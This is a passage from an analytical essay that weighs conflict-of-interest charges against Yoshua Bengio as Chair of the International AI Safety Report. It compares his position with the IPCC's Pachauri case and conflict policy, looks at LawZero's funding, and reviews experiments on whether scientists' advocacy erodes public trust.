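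In the interim report's section on loss of control, the writers cite three times the short paper on AI risks that Bengio, Hinton and others released before the Bletchley summit. In one place they attribute an emphasis on loss-of-control scenarios to "some leading researchers", citing only this paper. Bengio is its first author, and Sören Mindermann, the Report's scientific lead, is its last, but readers can discover this only by looking up the number in the list of references. The paper was an obvious one to cite, but the writers could have added a few words to say that these researchers included the Chair. Nobody is known to have counted how often the later editions cite Bengio.

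The description of the 2023 extinction statement, which Bengio had signed, also changed between reports. The interim report noted that hundreds of researchers had signed it "though without explicitly referring to loss of control". The January 2025 report said that loss of control was among the concerns that had led people to sign. This is probably true of many signatories, including Bengio, but it uses a statement that does not mention loss of control as evidence of concern about it. Neither passage notes that the Chair was a signatory.

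Going by the tables of contents, loss of control took up about 3 of the 27 pages on risks in the interim report (11%). It had 10 of 96 pages in January 2025 (10%, slightly less than environmental damage) and 8 of 52 in 2026 (15%). Its share grew by half between the last two reports because the 2026 report narrowed its scope to emerging risks. That change had a reasonable public justification, and 15% is still a modest share. But it shows how a decision about scope can direct readers' attention towards the dangers that worry Bengio most, whether or not he intended it, without the report advocating any policy.

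### The American decision of 2026

The United States did not back the second edition. The only sign of this in the document is that no US nominee is listed. Saif M. Khan of the US Department of Commerce was on the Panel for the interim report and the January 2025 edition. The 2026 edition lists nominees from the EU, the OECD, the UN and 29 countries, including China. The countries are the same as in January 2025, except for the United States.

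The change seems to have come late. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025) still listed 30 countries on the Panel in November, although that number may have come from an earlier text. A missing name also does not show whether American officials commented on drafts before withdrawing their support.

The US government is not known to have given a reason for the decision, and no known source attributes it to Bengio's advocacy. He had signed the superintelligence statement in October 2025, shortly before the United States disappeared from the list, but the change of administration may have mattered more. Donald Trump took office nine days before the first edition came out, so the officials who had nominated Khan belonged to the previous administration. A general dislike of international work on AI risk would explain the decision at least as well as an objection to the Chair.

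The other 29 countries all stayed, which is mild evidence that Bengio's campaigning did not make the Report unacceptable to governments that oppose strict regulation. The evidence is only mild because few of them have leading AI companies to protect, and because a country that lets its expert give technical feedback has not endorsed the text.

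## The conflict-of-interest charges examined

Critics have objected to Bengio's allies, his donors and his predictions about AI, and one national nominee complained about the tone of the interim report. None of them is known to have argued that a conflict of interest makes him unfit to be Chair, though somebody may have said so in private or in a place few people read. So anyone examining the charge has to construct it from the facts of his career and borrow a standard from another field, since the Report's own rules don't provide one.

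### What critics have alleged

Brownell made the broadest accusation in her November 2023 investigation for The Logic. She wrote that the headlines about AI risk were related to a "coordinated and well-funded global effort" to convince lawmakers and the public of an existential threat. As evidence, she noted that the organisers of the two big letters of 2023 shared a major donor, Open Philanthropy, which also paid for technology fellows in the US Senate. She added that most of the organisations behind the Bletchley summit had links to effective altruism. Bengio's commission came out of that summit, so this is the closest she came to questioning his appointment. She mentioned the appointment itself only as a sign that politicians listened to him.

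Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute told Brownell that his organisation had received nothing from Open Philanthropy since 2020 and had no affiliation with effective altruism. Bengio denied belonging to the movement or to either group, but did not directly answer when she asked whether the movement's ideas had influenced him. Brownell left open whether he shared its worldview or only its concern about AI.

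A donor who fears extinction will naturally give money to people who already fear it, so a shared donor does not show that the signatories took instructions or that the danger is imaginary. A remark by Kyunghyun Cho, an AI researcher at New York University, is more troubling for the Report. He told Brownell that the abundance of money from effective altruists had probably influenced which subjects junior researchers chose. If donors with one particular worry pay for much of the research on it, even a fair review of that research will reflect the imbalance, and replacing Bengio would not fix that.

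Richard Sutton's harshest criticism was not directed at Bengio. He complained of people "using all the levers to generate fear", referring to authors such as Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Max Tegmark, whose books he had read. He did say that Bengio and Hinton had "gone to the side of fear", but he did not accuse either of profiting from it.

The next criticism came on 3 June 2025, the day LawZero launched. In the Financial Times article *"Godfather" of AI calls out latest models for lying to users*, Criddle (2025) reported that many of Bengio's funders "subscribe to the 'effective altruism' movement". She added that unnamed critics accused the movement of dwelling on hypothetical disasters and ignoring present harms such as bias. The Decoder also linked the funders to effective altruism, and Fortune (2026) later described two of them as "existential-risk funders".

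Bengio told Criddle that LawZero would insulate its research from commercial pressures and that nonprofits did not have the "misaligned incentive" of companies. This is a reasonable answer to concerns about profit, but it does not address the concern that donors with a strong belief will prefer research that confirms it.

| Critic | Date | Claim | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brownell | November 2023 | A "coordinated and well-funded global effort" lies behind the warnings | The movement and its donors |
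| Richard Sutton | November 2023 | Bengio and Hinton have "gone to the side of fear" | Their judgement |
| Ramón Brena, retired AI researcher | November 2023 | The links between the groups promoting a message of doom deserve more scrutiny | The groups and their donors |
| Amir Hajian, of the company Arteria AI | November 2023 | Strict rules could help Big Tech "build a moat around itself" | The leading AI companies |
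| Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee | May 2024 | The tone of the interim report is "excessively negative" | The text |
| Criddle, citing unnamed critics | June 2025 | Many of LawZero's funders belong to a movement that neglects current harms | LawZero's donors |

Sutton and Seoighe disagreed with what Bengio or his colleagues had written or said. Hajian alleged a self-interested motive, but he attributed it to companies such as OpenAI. Brownell and Criddle came closer to alleging a conflict of interest because they wrote about money. A charge against Bengio as Chair would also have to claim that the money gives him a stake in the Report's findings. Neither journalist made that argument, and Criddle did not mention the Report.

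### The charges against Rajendra Pachauri

The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, has faced a public dispute over its chair's outside interests. Rajendra Pachauri had led the panel since 2002 while running The Energy and Resources Institute (TERI), a nonprofit in India. In December 2009 Christopher Booker and Richard North accused him in the Sunday Telegraph of "making a fortune from his links with 'carbon trading' companies". They claimed the payments "must run into millions of dollars", according to the climate blog Hot Topic.

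TERI hired the accountants KPMG to examine Pachauri's finances. *Climate Chief Cleared Over Payments* (Harvey, 2010) reported KPMG's finding that companies including Toyota and Credit Suisse had paid for his advice, but that all the money had gone to TERI. KPMG found no evidence of "personal fiduciary benefits" to him, according to Monbiot and Randerson in *IPCC Head Pachauri's Financial Dealings Spotless, Review Concludes*.

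The newspaper apologised in August 2010. Its editors accepted KPMG's finding and wrote that they had not meant to suggest Pachauri was corrupt, according to Rediff's *UK daily apologises to IPCC chief Pachauri*. They also withdrew the article and paid his lawyers about £53,000. His only significant income was a £45,000 salary from TERI, according to National Geographic's *Pachauri Reflects on Cancun, Upcoming IPCC Reports on Renewable Energy, Extreme Weather*.

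The charge of personal enrichment therefore failed. But KPMG's client was TERI, the institute that Pachauri ran, and a determined critic would hold that against the review. The companies' money also went to TERI, so the finding that he kept none of it leaves open whether the institute benefited from having the IPCC's chair as its director. Bengio's position at LawZero raises the same question.

#### The review of 2010

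By the time of the apology, a wider review was almost finished. In March 2010 Pachauri and the UN Secretary-General had asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to examine how the IPCC worked. The IPCC was being criticised for errors in its 2007 report, the most embarrassing of which concerned how fast Himalayan glaciers were melting. The Council appointed twelve experts under Harold Shapiro, a former president of Princeton.

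The InterAcademy Council's *Climate change assessments* (2010) noted the questions about Pachauri's work for energy companies, but Shapiro's committee did not investigate them because this was outside its mandate. The Independent pointed out that the committee did not criticise him personally. But it found that the IPCC had no conflict-of-interest policy for its chair or authors, and urged the panel to adopt a rigorous one.

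Shapiro and his colleagues wrote that a conflict of interest is "something more than a strong view or bias". It requires an interest, usually a financial one, that the person's participation could directly affect. But they also suggested, borrowing from the US National Research Council, that the IPCC look for signs of "a fixed position on a particular issue" in a candidate's testimony, speeches, interviews and publications. Bengio's Senate testimony would fall within that list.

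The committee dealt with advocacy separately, under communications. Some IPCC leaders had made public statements that seemed to support particular climate policies, and the committee warned that "straying into advocacy can only hurt IPCC's credibility". It recommended guidelines on who could speak for the panel and how.

It also wanted each chair to serve for only one assessment, because it considered two terms, or twelve years, too long in such a contested field. According to the United Nations, Shapiro said this was not a comment on the current leadership. Bengio has already led two full editions of the Report, which would exceed a one-assessment limit, but he has served for about half the length of a single IPCC term.

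In its response to the review, the UK government (2010) declared full confidence in the IPCC's chair but suggested that government representatives lead the discussion of the reforms, "to avoid any apparent conflict of interest". However, the rules it published for the Report in 2024 never require the Chair to step aside.

### The climate panel's policy

The IPCC adopted its conflict-of-interest policy in Abu Dhabi in May 2011. The policy does not bind Bengio, but it is a useful standard for judging his case because experts designed it for a similar body after a dispute, and British officials named the IPCC as an inspiration for the Report's own principles.

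The IPCC (2011, para. 11) defines a conflict of interest as a current professional, financial or other interest that could significantly impair a person's objectivity or create "an unfair advantage for any person or organization". If the circumstances would lead a reasonable person to suspect either, there is a potential conflict, and whoever holds the interest has to disclose it.

Under paragraph 12 of the policy, holding a view "that one believes to be correct" is not a conflict of interest if the person does not stand to gain from it. A conflict exists only where someone could secure a "direct and material gain" from the outcome. The policy classes a strongly held point of view as bias, and the remedy is to choose teams with a balance of perspectives. IPBES, the UN's equivalent body for biodiversity, makes the same distinction.

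Paragraphs 11 and 12 are not fully consistent. Under paragraph 11, an advantage for an organisation is enough to create a conflict of interest, while paragraph 12 seems to require a gain for the individual. The difference hardly matters for most scientists, but it can determine whether the head of a nonprofit has a conflict.

The version that the IPCC (2024) now uses keeps both paragraphs and adds a procedure:

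- Nominees for the panel's leadership, including the chair, fill in a disclosure form before the election and report any changes every year.
- A committee of senior officials and two legal experts reviews the forms. Members step aside when the committee discusses their own case.
- The committee and the person concerned look for a way to resolve a conflict, for example by selling an investment or by keeping out of certain decisions.
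- A nominee with a conflict that nobody can resolve cannot stand for election. The committee can make an exception for an author whose contribution is unique, but then it has to publish the conflict and its reasons. There is no such exception for the chair.

The forms are confidential, so if Bengio had filled one in, the public would probably know no more about LawZero's donors than it does today. But somebody other than Bengio would have read the answers and made a decision.

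The IPCC's policy has not settled every hard case. By April 2014 its conflict-of-interest committee had asked an expert advisory group whether IPCC leaders had a conflict if they also sat on their governments' delegations to climate negotiations, according to the IPCC (2018). Bengio's work on the EU code of practice raises a similar problem, since he assessed the evidence in one official role and helped turn it into rules in another. Because the committee sought outside advice on such a question, Bengio can hardly be blamed for not treating the answer as obvious.

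### Financial gain

To show a financial conflict, a critic has to establish that Bengio or his organisation has money at stake, that the Report could affect that money, and that the stake is direct enough to count as a conflict.

LawZero has money at stake, since Canada and Germany have promised it up to C$300 million, but Bengio's personal stake is much less clear. The Report could plausibly affect LawZero's income because it assesses the kind of safeguard LawZero wants to build, though no funder is known to have cited the Report as a reason for giving.

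The charge is weak under paragraph 12 of the climate panel's policy, because a gain for LawZero is not obviously a "direct and material gain" for Bengio. It is much stronger under paragraph 11, because a reasonable person could suspect that an alarming finding about safeguards would help LawZero compete with other laboratories for public money. Bengio would at least have had to declare LawZero, because the panel's form covers seats on nonprofit boards, research support from organisations with an interest in the subject, and any "competitive advantage" that the person's work for the panel could bring.

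Research on IPCC authors supports the stricter reading. Thorstensen, a researcher in Oslo, studied writing teams whose members held patents in the fields they advised on, and argued that the patents increased the risk of bias. A patent holder owns part of a proposed solution. Bengio may not legally own any part of Scientist AI, but his reputation and LawZero's budget both depend on people believing it is a promising solution.

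The best reply is that LawZero followed from convictions Bengio had already described to the Senate. According to Criddle, he gave up his post as scientific director of Mila to concentrate on LawZero. It would also be hard to find a qualified chair with no stake, because most leading AI researchers work for AI companies, advise them or depend on grants. Company employees would often own shares as well.

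That reply makes a corrupt motive very unlikely, but a conflict of interest does not require one. The IPCC's policy explicitly excludes any judgement of a person's character or ability to stay objective. An honest chair can still have an interest that someone else ought to examine.

The timing weakens the charge, because the IPCC's policy counts only current interests and LawZero launched after the first full edition had come out. But the policy treats a pending job application as a current interest, and by the same logic a pending request for funds should count too. LawZero had nearly $30 million at launch, and large donors rarely decide quickly, so Bengio may have been asking for money while he was finishing the January 2025 edition. This is a guess, and the dates of his first approaches to donors would confirm or refute it.

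Those dates are not public, and neither are the size of the private grants, the conditions attached to the government money, or Bengio's pay, if any. An accountant could answer all of this fairly quickly, as KPMG did for Pachauri. Only Bengio and the Secretariat could say whether he kept out of any decisions about passages on safeguards, or whether anyone suggested he should. On the available evidence, LawZero is a potential conflict of interest that Bengio has partly disclosed and nobody is known to have assessed.

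### Prior commitment

The second version of the charge, which does not depend on money, is that the Report's assessment of catastrophic risk leans Bengio's way because he had made up his mind about that risk before he took the job and he controls the final wording.

The first three steps are easy to defend using his Senate testimony, the Report's contents and the 2024 rules. A scientist who has told legislators what he thinks the evidence shows has a reputation to protect, and might find it hard to sign a text that contradicts him. He could skew the text without being dishonest, by slightly overrating the studies that support him a few dozen times, in places no reader would notice.

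The last step in the argument against Bengio is the weak one. Comparing his essay with the Report mostly favours him, because the Report left open the questions he had answered in his own name.

This version of the charge does not describe a conflict of interest under the climate panel's definition. Paragraph 12 classes a sincere conviction as bias, and the recommended remedy is balance. The Report has some balance, since Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan worked on it alongside people who share Bengio's alarm.

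But the IPCC can rely on balance partly because its chair has less power over the text than Bengio does. Chapter authors have the final say on their chapters' content, according to the InterAcademy Council, and governments approve the summaries for policymakers. A climate chair with strong opinions would have to persuade hundreds of authors and almost two hundred governments. Under the Report's rules, Bengio has to listen to his writers and the Expert Advisory Panel but can then overrule them. Under the IPCC's own policy, committees are supposed to consider how much influence a person has and whether he shares responsibility with a team. By those criteria, a prior commitment matters more in Bengio's job than it did in Pachauri's.

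The British government probably could not have found a leading researcher without a public position on AI's dangers. Yann LeCun would have brought the opposite conviction to Bengio's, and people who doubt the dangers would be wrong to call him neutral. A less famous scientist might have had no public position, but might also have found it harder to get thirty governments to cooperate. The realistic alternatives were two co-chairs who disagreed with each other, or a single chair with less control over the wording.

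It is also debatable whether Bengio's position is "fixed" in the InterAcademy Council's sense. He changed his mind about the danger in 2023, and in January 2026 he said he had become much more optimistic about a technical solution. But he has not moved towards the view that the danger is exaggerated, and a sceptic would want evidence that he could. The IPCC did not adopt the Council's idea of looking for fixed positions. The public statements section of its form covers only testimony or expert opinion given on behalf of a company or other organisation. Bengio testified on his own behalf, so he could truthfully have answered "no".

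A record of drafts and comments would settle this charge. IPCC authors had to document a response to every reviewer comment (90,000 for the 2007 assessment), and review editors checked that they dealt fairly with real controversies. The 2024 rules for the Report require neither. With such a record, a researcher could compare how often the writers accepted comments that a passage was too alarming and comments that it was too reassuring. If Bengio and his colleagues rejected the "too alarming" comments much more often, without better reasons, the charge would have real support. Roughly equal rates would be good evidence in his favour.

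### The authority of the office

The third version of the charge is that Bengio uses the standing of his office to help campaigns that the governments behind the Report never agreed to support. This is not quite a conflict of interest either, and misuse of office is a better name for it, although one could argue that he gives an "unfair advantage" to organisations such as the Future of Life Institute. The InterAcademy Council likewise treated advocacy by IPCC leaders as a problem for the panel's communications strategy, not its conflict policy.

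The charge first requires that Bengio invoke his role as chair when he campaigns. He sometimes does, as in his mid-2024 essay, but more often he leaves it out, as in his letter on SB 1047. The journalist who interviewed him for Transformer labelled some of his answers as a researcher's opinions.

A critic could reply that leaving out the title makes little difference. The InterAcademy Council warned that people may take a representative's opinion for the official position "regardless of how the representative voices his or her views". Journalists sometimes confuse the two. When Bengio presented the first full edition in Paris in February 2025, the caption in Free Malaysia Today's *International report warns against loss of control over AI* (2025) said the Report had "pushed for tighter regulations". The Report makes no policy recommendations, so an editor apparently mistook the Chair's opinions,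 or the general mood of the event, for its findings. One caption doesn't show how common this mistake is.

The charge also depends on his position as Chair helping the campaigns. This is doubtful, because organisers valued his name before he had the job and have mostly relied on his scientific reputation since. The same organisations would almost certainly have asked for his signature if he had never become Chair.

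The InterAcademy Council expected IPCC leaders to speak publicly about the panel's reports, and wanted them to avoid personal opinions "in this context" rather than altogether. By that standard, Bengio's CBS News interview, in which he called for a halt, is less of a problem than his much milder interview with Transformer. The CBS interview had no connection to the Report, whereas he gave the Transformer interview to promote the new edition and mixed its findings with his own views on treaties. The journalist's labels helped, but the Council's advice was to express such opinions on other occasions.

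It would help to know whether any campaign's organisers asked Bengio to use his title, and whether he has ever refused. It would help even more to know whether officials trust the Report less because of his campaigning. There is no direct evidence on that, but researchers have run experiments on a related question.

### Experiments on advocacy and trust

In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University tested whether advocacy damages a climate scientist's credibility. They published the results in 2017 as *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* They used a nationally representative sample of 1,235 Americans, according to Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*.

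Each participant read a short biography of a fictional scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and one Facebook post in which he promoted an interview about his work. In some versions of the post, he described new evidence on climate change or discussed the risks and benefits of several policies. In others, he called for action without saying what kind, asked for lower emissions from coal-fired power stations, or recommended building more nuclear power stations.

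One of Kotcher's co-authors reported in The Conversation that only the nuclear version made him less credible. Participants trusted him about as much when he campaigned against coal emissions as when he only described the evidence, and their trust in scientists in general did not noticeably fall. The team concluded that climate scientists have "considerable latitude" to engage in some kinds of advocacy.

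The experiment could still have missed a small loss of trust, because it used at least five versions of the post and each group had fewer than 250 people on average. Each participant saw one post, not a campaign lasting years. Participants rated all the posts as more scientific than political, and conservatives found Wilson less credible whether or not he advocated anything. In a commentary quoted in the publisher's release, *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017), the climate scientist Simon Donner welcomed the findings but warned scientists not to mistake them for "a green light" to say anything they liked.

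A later experiment had a very different result. In October 2020 the journal Nature endorsed Joe Biden for president. Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, recruited 4,260 Americans in the summer of 2021 and analysed the answers of the 3,885 who preferred Biden or Donald Trump. He randomly assigned half to read a summary of the endorsement and the rest to read about the journal's new visual design.

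Among Trump supporters, reading about the endorsement greatly reduced trust in Nature. The table gives the changes in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. A fall of 0.85 would move someone from the middle of a bell curve to about the bottom fifth.

| Statement | Trump supporters | Biden supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Nature is well informed | −0.85 | +0.11 |
| Nature is unbiased | −0.63 | +0.05 (not significant) |
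| US scientists are well informed | −0.13 | +0.05 (not significant) |
| US scientists are unbiased | −0.16 | +0.02 (not significant) |

The endorsement also affected what Trump supporters chose to read. When Zhang offered participants articles on how well vaccines worked against new variants of COVID-19, the share of Trump supporters who asked for Nature's article fell from 37% to 23%. The endorsement persuaded almost nobody that Biden was the better candidate.

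#### How far the results carry over

Neither experiment tested the chair of an official assessment, so applying the results to Bengio is an extrapolation. Like Wilson, he has mostly recommended policies. He has endorsed bills and signed letters but is not known to have endorsed a candidate in these campaigns, and SB 1047 divided Democrats as well as industry. Kotcher's milder result therefore fits his case better.

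However, Kotcher's nuclear result suggests that Bengio could lose credibility by calling for a halt to more capable AI. Wilson lost credibility when he backed a measure that was also specific and controversial. AI policy has also become more partisan since Trump called the warnings "hoaxes". If American officials come to see calls for a slowdown as an attack on their president, Bengio's advocacy could start to have the effects that Zhang measured, even though Bengio never mentions an election.

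In Zhang's experiment, Nature's endorsement reduced trust in Nature four to seven times as much as it reduced trust in US scientists, who had endorsed nobody. Like those scientists, the Report has endorsed nothing, but it has a much closer link to Bengio than the average US scientist has to Nature's editors, because he has the final say over its text. Any loss of trust in the Report would probably be smaller than Nature's but larger than the scientists'.

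Zhang also asked participants beforehand how likely they thought it was that Nature had endorsed a candidate. The loss of trust was two to three times as large among Trump supporters who had not expected an endorsement as among those who were sure of one. Officials who follow AI policy have known Bengio's opinions for years and may already have taken them into account. A minister who reads the Report first and later learns that its Chair wants to stop the technology could react more strongly. This is a practical argument for including a sentence about his public positions in the Report, because readers who learn of them at the start are less likely to feel misled.

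Both studies looked at ordinary Americans, whereas the Report is for policymakers in about thirty countries. Officials may care less about who signed what, because their advisers can check the evidence, or they may care more, because they have to defend their decisions against opponents who will look for any weakness in the source. A researcher could test this by giving officials from several countries the same passage on loss of control and telling a random half of them about the Chair's call for a halt. The researcher could then compare how much each group trusted the passage and whether they would cite it to their ministers.
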